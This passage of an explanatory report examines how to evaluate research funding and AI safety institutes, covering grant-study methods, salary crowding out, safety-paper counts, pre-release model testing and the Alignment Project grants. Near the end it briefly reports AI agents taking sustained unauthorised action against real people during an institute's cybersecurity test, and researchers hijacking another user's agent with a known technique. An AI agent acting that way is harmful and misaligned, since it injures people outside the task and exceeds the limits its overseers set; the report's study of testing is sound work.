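Two of the statistical checks look wrong. The study reports a Sargan test, which checks whether several instruments agree with one another, but it describes only one instrument. Han and colleagues correctly point out that this makes the test impossible. The study also reports an F-statistic of 66.9 for the instrument's strength, where a value above 10 usually counts as strong. With one instrument, the F-statistic should equal the square of the t-statistic, which gives about 23. That is still strong enough, but in the version with the most controls,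 the same calculation gives about 6, while the study reports 37.6.

Evgenidis and colleagues also define AI very broadly. They trained a classifier on about 2,000 patents, roughly half of them about AI, and it labelled 15 percent of all the European patents in their study as AI. The most informative words included "method", "data" and "image", so the results may describe digital technology in general.

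Han and colleagues also used an instrumental variable that combined the number of telephone subscribers in a city with its number of AI companies. This gave an estimated effect of 4.3 standard deviations, nearly twice their main estimate. But the instrument affects innovation directly, because AI companies file patents themselves. It is also partly a result of the policy, because the same study found that the zones increased the number of AI companies.

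Even a perfect instrument would not show whether Europe as a whole gained, because inventors may have moved between regions. Patent records include inventors' addresses, so Evgenidis and colleagues could check how much of the increase came from inventors who had previously filed patents in another region.

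## Comparing funded researchers with unfunded applicants

A funding agency knows who applied for a grant, how reviewers scored each proposal and who won. National strategies have no equivalent records because countries do not compete for them. Rejected applicants usually work in the same field as the winners and wanted to do similar research, so a worldwide boom in AI raises the output of both groups. One competition can also supply hundreds of rejected applicants, while a synthetic Canada has at most 17 clean donors. For these reasons, the best evidence on public research money comes from grants. Comparisons with rejected applicants can also test what recipients believe about their funding. For example, 42 percent of Canadian AI chairs said their research would not have taken place without the programme.

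### Winners were already ahead

Comparing grant winners with everyone else greatly exaggerates what a grant does. *Determining the Drivers of Academic Success in Surgery* covers 3,850 American academic surgeons. Those who had held a major grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, had a median of 109 papers, compared with 27 for those who had never had an NIH grant. But the NIH chooses people with strong records, and their totals include the papers that helped them win.

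Tracking only funded researchers over time is no better. In *Assessment of Sustainable Funding Impact by Exploiting Research Performance Indicators*, Umar and Hassan (2022) studied 23 researchers who had grants from Pakistan's fund for computing and communications research. They measured the change in each researcher's yearly output after the grant, but Pakistan's research was growing quickly at the time, so some of the change may have happened without the grants. Their data covered more than 42,000 Pakistani researchers, so they could have built a comparison group.

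Rejected applicants make a large difference to the answer. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* pools studies of medical grant competitions, with these averages for periods of four to five years:

| | Papers before | Papers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 15.0 | 17.6 | +2.6 |
| Rejected applicants | 11.3 | 12.9 | +1.6 |

Winners led rejected applicants by 3.7 papers before the competition and by 4.7 after it, so the difference-in-differences estimate is one paper. Winners' output grew by 17 percent and rejected applicants' by 14 percent, so the effect is only about 3 percent. Even this could be too high if reviewers were good at spotting people whose output was about to rise anyway.

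### Just above and just below the line

Regression discontinuity deals with that problem by comparing applicants just above a funding cut-off with those just below it. Suppose Norland's agency scores AI proposals out of 100 and funds every one that gets at least 70.

| Score | Funded? | Average papers over the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | No | 8 |
| 65–69 | No | 9 |
| 70–74 | Yes | 13 |
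| 75–79 | Yes | 14 |

Winners wrote five more papers than rejected applicants on average. But output also rises by one paper from band to band on each side of the line, because reviewers can partly tell who will do well. The evaluator removes this advantage in three steps:

1. Keep only applicants whose scores were fairly close to the cut-off.
2. Estimate how output rises with the score, separately for rejected applicants and for winners.
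3. Extend both lines to the cut-off and measure the gap between them.

The line for rejected applicants reaches 9.5 papers at the cut-off and the line for winners starts at 12.5, so the grant added three papers.

Comparing applicants just above and below a cutoff of 70 works if nothing else that affects output changes abruptly there. An applicant who scored 70 may be slightly better than one who scored 69, but mostly had luckier reviewers. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* supports this for funded NIH grants ranked between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, where lower is better. Grants that led to at least six papers had an average percentile of 9.2, and the less productive half had 9.9. Scores are more informative over a wider range. *Taking Stock*, Sampat's review of research on the NIH, describes a study in which scores predicted publications,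 highly cited papers and patents even after accounting for applicants' prestige. The evaluator therefore has to compare only applicants near the cutoff, which leaves fewer people and a larger margin of error.

Two standard checks are that applicants' output before the competition does not jump at the funding cut-off and that there is no unusual cluster of applicants just above it.

### When panels override the scores

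Many agencies let a panel fund some proposals that score below the line and reject some that score above it. The evaluator should still compare everyone just above the line with everyone just below it, whether or not they got the money. Comparing funded applicants with unfunded ones would bring back selection bias, because the panel picks the people it thinks are best.

Suppose 20 percent of applicants just below the line get a grant and 80 percent of those just above it do, and that output jumps by 1.8 papers at the line. Then

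effect of a grant = jump in papers ÷ jump in the chance of funding = 1.8 ÷ 0.6 = 3.

When funders sometimes override the score cutoff, evaluators can use a fuzzy regression discontinuity. They divide the jump in papers at the cutoff by the increase in the chance of funding. If overrides are so common that this chance rises only from 45 to 55 percent, they have to divide by 0.1, so an error of half a paper in the jump becomes an error of five papers in the estimated effect of funding.

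Changing the scores themselves distorts the comparison more. Suppose ten applicants score 69 and ten score 70. In each group, eight would write nine papers without a grant and two would write 14. The panel recognises the two strongest applicants with 69 and raises them to 70. The group at 69 would then average nine papers and the group at 70 about 10.7, a gap of 1.7 papers even if grants do nothing. The only remedy is to use the original scores, if the agency kept them.

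The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren published work in 2011 that applied the fuzzy method to NIH applicants. According to Sampat, they found that winning a postdoctoral fellowship made people publish more and more likely to stay active in research. In their work, NIH funding had a small effect of about one extra publication over five years.

An estimate of this kind applies to applicants near the cut-off. These are the right people to study when a government is deciding whether to slightly increase or cut a budget, because they would gain or lose a grant. The estimate shows much less about the effect of funding the strongest applicants.

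### Matching winners with similar applicants

Matching covers more of the winners. The evaluator pairs each winner with a rejected applicant who is similar on the available data, then compares what the two publish later. This removes only the differences that the evaluator can measure, so if winners also had better ideas or more ambition, the comparison will overstate the grant's effect.

Heyard and Hottenrott (2020), in *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination*, reduce this problem by matching funded and unfunded applicants with similar review scores. Their data cover 20,476 applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation, where Heyard worked, and 8,793 researchers. The cut-off for funding varied with the quality of each round's proposals and the money available, so even some highly rated projects were not funded. Matched applicants were also in the same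 field and year and had a similar chance of winning, estimated from their age, gender, type of institution and earlier publications.

Using a regression, they also estimated that an average researcher published 4.64 articles a year without a grant and 5.6 with one, or 21 percent more. The effect was largest for researchers under 45 and over 65.

Heyard and Hottenrott's matched result is similar in percentage terms, but they misstate its size. They took the logarithm of articles plus one and found a gap of 0.188 in the first year. Since e^0.188 is 1.21, the winners' figure for articles plus one was about 21 percent higher. Heyard and Hottenrott describe this as 1.2 more articles, which treats a ratio as a number of papers. Converting the two averages back gives roughly 3.1 and 2.4 articles, a gap of about 0.7. They make the same mistake with preprints, reporting a gap of about 0.06 a year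 as "about one additional preprint".

Some of the 21 percent probably reflects who won grants rather than the effect of the funding. Applicants were matched on their publications from the five years before they entered the data. For someone who entered in 2005 and held a grant in 2015, those years are 2000 to 2004, so the match could miss a sharp rise in output in 2010. Recent review scores would reflect only part of that rise. The results also depend heavily on a small number of rejected applicants, because about a tenth of the comparison group served as a match more than 160 times each.

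Another matched comparison, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, looked at successful and unsuccessful British applicants and gave more weight to the unsuccessful ones who most resembled the winners. After this weighting, the difference in publications per year was almost zero, and the award made no clear difference to citations. But the winners later brought in much more research money. An award can therefore help a career without adding papers, and a study with a long follow-up may be measuring the effects of later grants as well as the first.

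When an agency does not release its scores, some evaluators look for an instrumental variable. *Political Hegemony, Imitation Isomorphism, and Project Familiarity* (Ding and Bu, 2024) uses three instruments to study 9,501 American social science grants: a scholar's influence in academia, imitation of successful colleagues, and familiarity with the funding programme. It found that funding increased output. The first instrument is doubtful, because influential scholars may also find it easier to publish.

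### A CIFAR programme in astrophysics

Matching can also help separate a programme's effect from the growth of its field, even without rejected applicants. CIFAR, which runs the Canadian AI chairs programme, has brought together researchers who study gravity and the early universe since the mid-1980s. It mainly pays for meetings and small grants, while others cover most research costs. Astronomers everywhere now publish more, and with more co-authors, than they did then, so a rise in members' output could partly reflect the growth of the field.

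In *Assessing the impacts of convening experts*, Buehler, Daley and Demes (2024) paired each of the programme's 93 members with someone from a pool of 26,177 co-authors. They looked for people with a similar first year of publication, total number of papers and number of co-authors. Buehler and Daley had previously worked at CIFAR.

| Papers from 1996 to 2021 | Programme members | Matched co-authors |
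|---|---|---|
| Citations per paper | 95.8 | 64 |
| Citations relative to the field's average | 3.63 | 2.78 |
| Patents citing the papers | 191 | 1,074 |

The study cannot show whether the programme increased the number of papers, because it matched people on their output over their whole careers. If membership had doubled someone's output, that person would have been matched with a co-author who had published just as much. Judging by the citation totals, members published about 13,500 papers and the comparison group about 13,600, and these numbers are close because of the matching.

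The 50 percent lead in citations per paper is also weak evidence, since CIFAR mostly invited established researchers, whose work may already have been cited more. Members' much denser network of joint papers has a similar explanation, because Buehler and colleagues compared a group that CIFAR had brought together, some of whom had collaborated before the group began, with 93 people chosen one by one.

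Matching researchers on their publication records from before they joined would remove most of this bias. For the Canadian AI chairs, an evaluator could choose the chairs' co-authors in other countries whose paper and citation counts had grown similarly up to 2016, then compare the two groups from 2018. The comparison would still favour Canada if the government had recruited people whose best work was about to appear.

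### Why estimates of the same thing differ

Many rejected applicants find other money. Suppose a research group produces one extra paper for every €100,000 it receives. A winner gets €500,000 and writes five extra papers, while a similar rejected applicant finds €300,000 elsewhere and writes three. A study comparing the two would report that the €500,000 grant added two papers. That is the correct effect of winning the grant, but the groups' funding differed by only €200,000, so each €100,000 still produced one extra paper.

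Public funding as a whole produces more research than the study suggests. The €300,000 came from another funder, which may have turned someone else down as a result. The study does not count the papers that person would have written. If the government closed every grant programme at once, far fewer people would find a replacement. Jacob and Lefgren's estimate of one paper in five years therefore probably understates what NIH money produces.

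Studies of whole universities avoid some of this by measuring each one's total research funding. Heyard and Hottenrott cite two such studies, which used universities' connections to powerful congressional committees as a source of outside variation in funding. An extra $1 million produced 10 to 16 more articles, but some of those articles may come from researchers hired from rival universities.

Swiss estimates may exceed the American ones partly because the Swiss foundation provides most of the country's competitive research money, which leaves rejected applicants with fewer alternatives. But Swiss universities get more than 70 percent of their funding from core budgets, so rejected applicants can usually keep working. The weaker Swiss research design is at least as likely to explain the larger estimates.

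### From researchers to whole research areas

A study of individual winners also misses the effects on anyone else who uses their discoveries. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015; final version 2019) looked for those effects by comparing whole areas of medical research.

One study used a quirk in how the NIH awards grants. Scientific committees rank proposals by method or topic, such as cell signalling. Institutes, most of them devoted to a disease or part of the body, then fund the proposals assigned to them, best-ranked first, until their money runs out. Suppose the cell-signalling committee puts two proposals at the 12th percentile, one on cancer and one on diabetes. If the cancer institute's money runs out at the 10th percentile and the diabetes institute's at the 15th, only the diabetes proposal gets a grant. Research areas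 with equally good proposals can therefore receive quite different amounts of funding.

An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.3 more patents by companies, or about one for every two to three grants. Azoulay and colleagues counted all company patents on related subjects, including those that did not cite NIH research. This total would not have risen if public money had merely replaced company research in the area. About half of the extra patents concerned diseases other than the one the money was for, so counting only patents for the targeted disease would have missed them.

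This is stronger evidence than most studies of AI policy offer, because a ranking rule, rather than how promising an area looked, caused the differences in funding. But it compares areas only with each other, so it misses any effect they share. For example, if a larger NIH budget raised biologists' pay in every area, the comparison would not capture that cost.

More recently, Azoulay, Sampat and two colleagues asked what would have happened if the NIH had been 40 percent smaller from 1980 to 2007. As Clancy, in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, explains, they used review scores to identify the bottom 40 percent of grants, then looked for links to drugs approved since 2000. Clancy is one of the study's authors. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* gives the results for 557 drugs:

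- 51.4 percent had a patent citing at least one paper funded by a grant that the smaller budget would have cut.
- For 11.7 percent, at least a quarter of the cited research came from such grants.
- Fourteen drugs had patents that directly acknowledged one of these grants.

These figures show how widely drug companies use research from lower-ranked grants, but not how many drugs the cut would have prevented, because a patent can cite a paper that its inventors could have done without. The study acknowledges this and adds that it may have missed drugs that relied on NIH research through one more intermediate step. The exercise also assumes that researchers who lost these grants would have found no other funding and that other costs would have stayed the same. With 40 percent less to spend, the NIH would probably have faced lower salaries, so its remaining money would have gone further.

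### When a bigger budget raises salaries

Grant effects do not add up to a national effect, mainly because of salaries. The winner of one extra grant can hire a researcher at the going rate, but when a government expands a whole field at once, all the winners compete for the same people, which pushes up salaries.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American survey data to measure how government research spending affects pay. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists responds slowly to higher pay. He found that the spending raised pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the study, civil and chemical engineers saw no such increase, which makes a general rise in engineers'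 pay a less likely explanation. Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of the effects of research policy may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

Suppose Norland has 2,000 AI researchers, and nobody can train more in the short run. The government spends €100 million a year on their salaries, and companies together spend the same amount. The government then raises its salary spending by 20 percent.

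| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Government budget | €100 million | €120 million |
| Company budgets | €100 million | €100 million |
| Salary | €100,000 | €110,000 |
| Researchers paid by the government | 1,000 | 1,091 |
| Researchers paid by companies | 1,000 | 909 |
| All researchers | 2,000 | 2,000 |

There is now €220 million for 2,000 people, so the average salary rises by 10 percent. The growth in research that the government pays for is

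1.20 ÷ 1.10 = 1.09,

or about 9 percent rather than 20. The 91 extra researchers all came from companies, which can afford fewer people at the new salary. Economists call this crowding out. Norland as a whole does no more research than before, and most of the new money has gone into higher pay for people who were already there.

Comparing grant winners with rejected applicants would not reveal the effect of higher salaries, because both groups face them. The comparison could correctly find that each grant added papers even if the national total stayed the same.

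The example is more pessimistic than Goolsbee's estimate because it assumes that the number of researchers is fixed and that all the money goes on salaries. If salaries were 60 percent of costs, and the prices of computers and everything else stayed the same, a 10 percent pay rise would increase total costs by 6 percent. Government-funded research would then grow by about 13 percent (1.20 ÷ 1.06). Training more researchers would help even more. If Norland could add 100, the average salary would settle near €105,000 and the country would have 5 percent more people doing research.

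### What this means for AI

AI resembles the defence work in Goolsbee's study because a doctorate takes years to complete, and governments and companies want the same people. In Canada, higher pay was partly the aim, and some of the chairs' funding topped up their salaries.

When companies spend heavily on AI researchers, extra government funding can look like good value even if the total number of researchers doesn't change. If Norland's companies spent €1.9 billion on AI researchers instead of €100 million, the government's extra €20 million would raise total spending, and so salaries, by only 1 percent. The government could then pay for nearly 19 percent more researchers, or 188 people, but if the number of researchers were still fixed, all 188 would have left companies.

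If funding moves researchers from companies to universities, an evaluator who counts papers might see a large success, because university researchers usually publish more of their work than company researchers do. The move could be worth paying for if open research is more useful to others, or if the researchers go on to train students. But not all of the new papers would represent new research. A small country could avoid taking researchers from its own companies by hiring abroad, though other countries would then lose those researchers.

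Spillovers, by contrast, can make this comparison understate the effect of funding. If 100 new papers help other researchers in Norland write 30 more, the national gain is larger than the grant records show. Some of the 30 may come from rejected applicants, which would narrow the gap between them and the winners.

National data capture the effects of both spillovers and higher pay, but are much harder to interpret. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) classified every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five large American agencies. They found that increases outside defence led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity. Crowding out therefore does not seem to cancel the benefits of American research spending, perhaps because higher pay and more student places bring people into science over decades. These findings are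 reassuring about public research in general, but they don't provide an estimate for a five-year AI programme in a country with few spare researchers.

Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026) describes two ways of estimating the national return. One works down from total spending, and the other builds up from the number of researchers and their education. The second is more practical for an AI strategy. An evaluator can ask where each newly funded researcher worked before, how many people entered the field and how much pay rose. In Norland, an evaluator could use payroll and tax records to check whether the 91 extra researchers were new to research or had been doing similar work for a company the year before.

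## How much of the growth in AI safety research can be credited to government institutes

Research on AI safety, which aims to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, has grown much faster than AI research as a whole. The number of safety papers at leading conferences rose eightfold between 2023 and 2025, just as several governments were founding institutes to work on it. The field was growing worldwide anyway, so crediting the institutes with this growth risks repeating the mistake of Norland's minister. The institutes' size and start dates suggest that their own staff and grants account for only a small part of it.

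### The institutes in late 2026

Britain founded the first AI safety institute in November 2023. It tests advanced AI systems, sometimes before release, and both conducts and funds research on their risks. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its director says the new name reflects a clearer and more focused remit (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*).

The United States announced its own institute in the same month as Britain. It has changed names twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which implies that the British institute gets about $80 million a year.

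The American centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Its staff now answer informally to the White House, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports a plan to move three senior officials there. Congress may make the centre more secure. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish it in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

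British funding is growing. HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) but did not specify the period. The money would roughly double the institute's budget if spread over two years, or increase it by about half if spread over four.

Japan launched an institute in February 2024, and Canada launched one that November with C$50 million over five years. Australia has one too, and Britain's AI Security Institute lists agreements with it and with the French and German governments or their research bodies. The British and American bodies have dropped "safety" from their names, as has the institutes' international network. A search for papers by authors at an "AI Safety Institute" will therefore miss much of what those two bodies have published since 2025.

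### An eightfold rise in two years

The best count of safety papers is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which covers 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. *Whose Safety?* used language models to classify each paper, based on its title and abstract, by whether safety was a main aim.

| Year | All accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety's share |
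|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Safety papers have increased eightfold since 2023 because their share of conference papers grew about 4.3-fold and the conferences grew about 1.9-fold. The growth in a country's papers can be split the same way.

If safety had kept its 2023 share of accepted papers, the conferences would have accepted about 300 safety papers in 2025. Conference growth therefore explains only about 140 of the 1,122 extra papers, and the other 980 or so came from the increase in safety's share. AI writing tools may have helped the conferences grow, but they would raise safety's share only if safety researchers gained more from them than other researchers did.

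Classification errors are unlikely to have produced such a large rise. A second language model agreed with the first on which papers to keep for closer reading in 98 percent of cases, and on whether the topic was a main aim of the paper in 85 percent. When the two disagreed on the second question, a human reviewer sided with the first model in 29 of 34 cases.

The definition of safety research matters more. Silva counts research on "highly capable systems" as safety and puts most work on the reliability of narrower models in another category. Someone who studied how to fool image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2024 would enter the count when they switched, although the two problems are similar. So some of the rise probably comes from researchers who kept working on similar problems but moved to newer systems.

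### Why timing cannot separate the causes

Safety research was growing before any institute existed. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and found increasing growth since 2016. They finished their search on November 1, 2023, so the institutes can't have contributed to that growth. They think the spread of deep learning explains part of the growth.

Growth sped up after 2023, but the institutes were not the only new influence. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and within months researchers could study a powerful AI system and its failures without building one. Companies were also publishing influential safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies produced 383 of them, and Anthropic,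 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

In December 2023, one month after Britain founded its institute, OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt announced $10 million in private grants for safety research. Yearly data can't separate any effect of those grants from any effect of the institute.

How much credit the institutes get depends on what one assumes would have happened without them.

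| Safety research without the institutes | Papers in 2025 without them | Papers the institutes caused |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its 2023 share of the conferences | 300 | 982 |
| Grows by 68 percent a year, as it did from 2020 to 2023 | 449 | 833 |
| Grows as fast as it really did, because of chatbots, companies and donors | 1,282 | 0 |

Silva's totals are consistent with all three rows, but the institutes' records make the first two very hard to believe, at least if the papers had to come from the institutes' own people and money.

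The conferences accepted 420 more safety papers in 2024 than in 2023. Two of them, AAAI and ICLR, published a third of the papers counted for 2024, and researchers submitted those papers in August and September 2023, before Britain founded its institute. In May 2024 the British institute had just over 30 technical researchers, according to its progress report. Their work also included testing models, and each would have needed about 14 papers accepted that year to account for the increase.

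Grants came even later. The institute announced 20 awards for research on AI's wider risks to society in April 2025, which left little time to produce papers for that year's conferences. Its larger grant programme, the Alignment Project, announced its first 60 projects in February 2026, after Silva's data end. A contract worth up to £5 million with the research organisation Rethink Priorities dates from July 2025, according to *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), a notice from DSIT, the department that runs the institute. Such contracts can produce research under another organisation's name, so future evaluators will need to search acknowledgements as well as authors' addresses.

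If the institutes' staff wrote 100 of the conference papers in 2025, which is probably an overestimate, they would account for 9 percent of the increase since 2023. The research they added would be less than that, because the British institute recruited some of its leaders from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, where they could have kept publishing. The institutes' direct contribution was therefore probably less than a tenth of the growth up to 2025, although nobody has published a count of their papers.

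The institutes could have had a larger indirect effect by making safety a respectable career or by pointing researchers to new problems. In that case, the topics they promoted most should have grown. The British institute has published a lot on keeping control of AI agents, on deception and on dangerous capabilities. Yet control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk together account for only 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 761, but it was already an active field before 2023. Red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, accounts for 422. It fits the institutes' interests better, but companies and universities also do a lot of it.

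### Comparing countries

Comparisons between countries are even less useful for the institutes than for national AI strategies, partly because the numbers of papers are so small. If Norland produced 2 percent of the papers in Silva's count, it would have had about three in 2023 and 26 in 2025 just by keeping pace with overall growth. An institute that added five papers would have raised Norland's 2025 output by almost 20 percent, but one productive university group could do the same.

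There are few countries to compare, either with or without an institute. A synthetic control for Britain would require countries that do plenty of safety research but have no institute, and most countries with a strong safety field now have one.

Comparing countries that started institutes earlier with those that started later is little help in estimating the institutes' effect, because the start dates were so close together. Britain and the United States started theirs in November 2023, Japan in February 2024 and Canada in November 2024. Canada could serve as a comparison country without an institute for Japan only in 2024, and researchers had written many of that year's papers before Japan's institute opened.

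Governments set up the institutes in countries where the field was already strong. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, so safety research in the United States and Britain would probably have grown quickly without any public money. Anyone who compared these countries with Portugal or Chile would credit the institutes with research growth that came from the companies.

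Using AI ethics as the untargeted field in a triple difference would wrongly credit the institutes with growth in company research. Strauss and colleagues found that ethics and bias now receive attention only from academic researchers, so growth in company research would raise safety output but not ethics output, mainly in the countries with institutes. Ethics otherwise looks suitable, because it appears at the same conferences as safety and its share of papers stayed between about 5 and 7 percent throughout Silva's period while safety's rose.

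Even with more countries and better timing, a comparison between countries would still suffer from interference, because an institute in one country can affect research in others. The British institute opened an office in San Francisco in 2024, works with American companies and funds researchers abroad. Its papers often have authors in several countries. Most importantly, it releases much of its work for free. If a free testing tool helped every country equally, the comparison would not detect its benefit, even though shared benefits matter most for research meant to protect everyone.

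### Whether papers are the right outcome

Conference papers are also a poor record of what the institutes produce. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety, and that researchers often release new work as preprints or blog posts. The British institute publishes many of its results on its own website. One of its largest studies, an experiment on AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, appeared in the journal *Science*, so counts of conference papers omit it.

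Publishing is only part of a government institute's job. Britain's AI Security Institute writes in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its work with developers is meant to help governments understand the risks and help companies make their systems more secure. An institute could do both well and publish little.

### Testing models and fixing what the tests find

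By December 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to Beaumont. That number measures how much testing it did, but the effect of the tests depends on what companies did with the results, and there is some evidence about that.

From May 2025, OpenAI gave the institute unusually deep access to test the company's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI, the testers received unreleased versions of the safeguards and models with some protections removed. Few university researchers could get either. In separate work, CyberScoop reported, researchers at the American centre combined weaknesses in OpenAI's agent with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent in about half of their attempts.

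Companies also say they changed their systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the government testers' findings helped the company strengthen its protections against misuse, and CyberScoop reported that Anthropic restructured its safeguards after the tests. NIST, the American centre's parent agency, says the work led both companies to make concrete security improvements.

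This is better evidence of influence than the paper counts because it links a particular test to a particular change. But it comes from companies and agencies that want their partnership to look successful, and it doesn't show whether the companies would have found the same weaknesses themselves or through someone else. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists METR, a nonprofit, as an outside tester alongside the two government institutes.

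An evaluator could trace the effect of a test before a model's release as follows:

1. Keep a copy of the model and safeguards that the testers attacked.
2. Record each weakness and the date on which the testers reported it.
3. Record what the company changed, then repeat the attack on the version it plans to release.
4. Check whether the company or another tester had found the weakness independently.

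Suppose Norland's institute reports 20 weaknesses in a model and the company fixes 15 of them before release. The company's own team tested the same version without seeing the institute's report and found nine of those 15, so the institute can be credited with at most six fixes. If the company would have found those six a month after release, the benefit is that nobody could exploit them during that month.

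The last step is the hardest because companies rarely reveal what their own testers found. An institute could ask for this information under its access agreements and publish only totals. It should also weight vulnerabilities by how much harm they could do. Beaumont mentions a joint exercise that identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, but that total doesn't show how many were serious or how many were fixed.

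### Open tools

The British institute released Inspect, free software for testing language models, in spring 2024. It has since added tools for containing AI agents during tests and for running experiments on controlling them. Beaumont says governments, companies and academics around the world use these tools, and calls them the most widely used evaluation tools with government backing. He gives no usage figures, and few governments offer comparable tools.

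The number of papers and company safety reports that mention Inspect in their methods sections is a better measure than downloads, which are easy to count but can include thousands of downloads of the same package by automated systems. Some of the groups that used Inspect would otherwise have used other free software or written their own. The evaluator could ask a sample of them what they used before and how much time they saved. If Inspect saved 50 research groups three weeks of programming each, the gain would be about three years of work.

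A randomised trial would be stronger. When the institute's engineers can't support every group that requests help with the tools, the institute could choose among the groups by lottery. It could then compare how many tests the chosen and unchosen groups complete over the following year. This would measure the effect of the extra help, and the free software would remain available to all.

### Advice to government

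Advice may be the institutes' most valuable product, and it is the hardest to evaluate. The British institute briefs ministers and runs exercises with national security agencies. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents.

A recent episode shows the difficulty. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on November 29, 2026. The government published the letter the next day, the same day Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI could outpace human control. He wants the G20 group of large economies to reach a deal in 2027. The institute believed that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could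 outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

One day is very little time to form a foreign policy, so the letter may not have led to the call for a deal. Burnham may have wanted it to support a decision he had already made, though earlier briefings could still have persuaded him. To find out whether they did, an evaluator would need drafts of the policy from before and after each briefing, and interviews with officials who had argued for something else. Ministers could make this easier by writing down what they intend to do before they receive the institute's advice.

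### Readiness scores

International assessments of countries' preparedness for AI risks may look like a convenient alternative. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using laws, institutions and other publicly verifiable arrangements. It finds most of the countries relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical safety and evaluation.

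These scores record activity. If Norland opens an institute with ten employees, its score for institutions can rise before its staff have tested anything, so using the higher score as evidence that the institute works would be circular. The assessment warns against reading its results as a ranking. The scores are useful for finding out what a country lacks, such as a system for reporting AI incidents.

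### How much influence is plausible?

The case for the institutes rests mainly on their access to developers. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Computer Weekly that working directly with developers lets vulnerabilities be found and fixed before the systems are in wide use. Companies have confirmed that they changed their safeguards, and in doing so admitted that the old ones had weaknesses. Hundreds of millions of people use some of these products, so fixing one serious weakness could be worth more than dozens of papers. The British institute also costs very little compared with what the companies spend.

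There are also good reasons to doubt how much credit the institutes deserve. Nearly all the evidence of their influence comes from the institutes themselves, their governments or the companies they test. Those companies take part voluntarily and could restrict access if they disliked the results. An institute that hires from a small pool of specialists also leaves fewer for universities and nonprofit testers, much as Norland's grants drew researchers out of its companies.

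Testing can also cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that during a routine cybersecurity test in 2026, AI agents it was running took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An estimate of the institute's effect would need to subtract the harm from that incident, while allowing for what everyone learned from it.

The institutes probably caused little of the growth in safety papers up to 2025. The British one has probably made some widely used AI systems harder to misuse, but the evidence is a handful of documented changes, too few to show how large the benefit was. The institutes' influence on papers could grow from 2026 onwards, as the researchers they fund begin to publish. Researchers who applied for those grants and did not get them are a good comparison group for measuring the grants' effect, but no comparison group that good exists for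 the institutes as a whole.

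## Designing an evaluation of an AI safety institute's research grants

The Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's largest grant programme, chose 60 projects from a shortlist of 101. Because the other 41 teams came close to winning, their later work gives some idea of what the winners would have done without the money. Nobody appears to have announced an evaluation that follows both groups. Such an evaluation could still start now, because the institute announced the awards only in February 2026.

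### The programme and its missing second round

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. On February 19, 2026, it announced the first 60 awards, for projects in eight countries, and new partners that brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of that, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes also fund the project.

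The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. About one in eight reached the shortlist, and about one in 13 won a grant. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. Many winners come from outside computer science. For example, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, and physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

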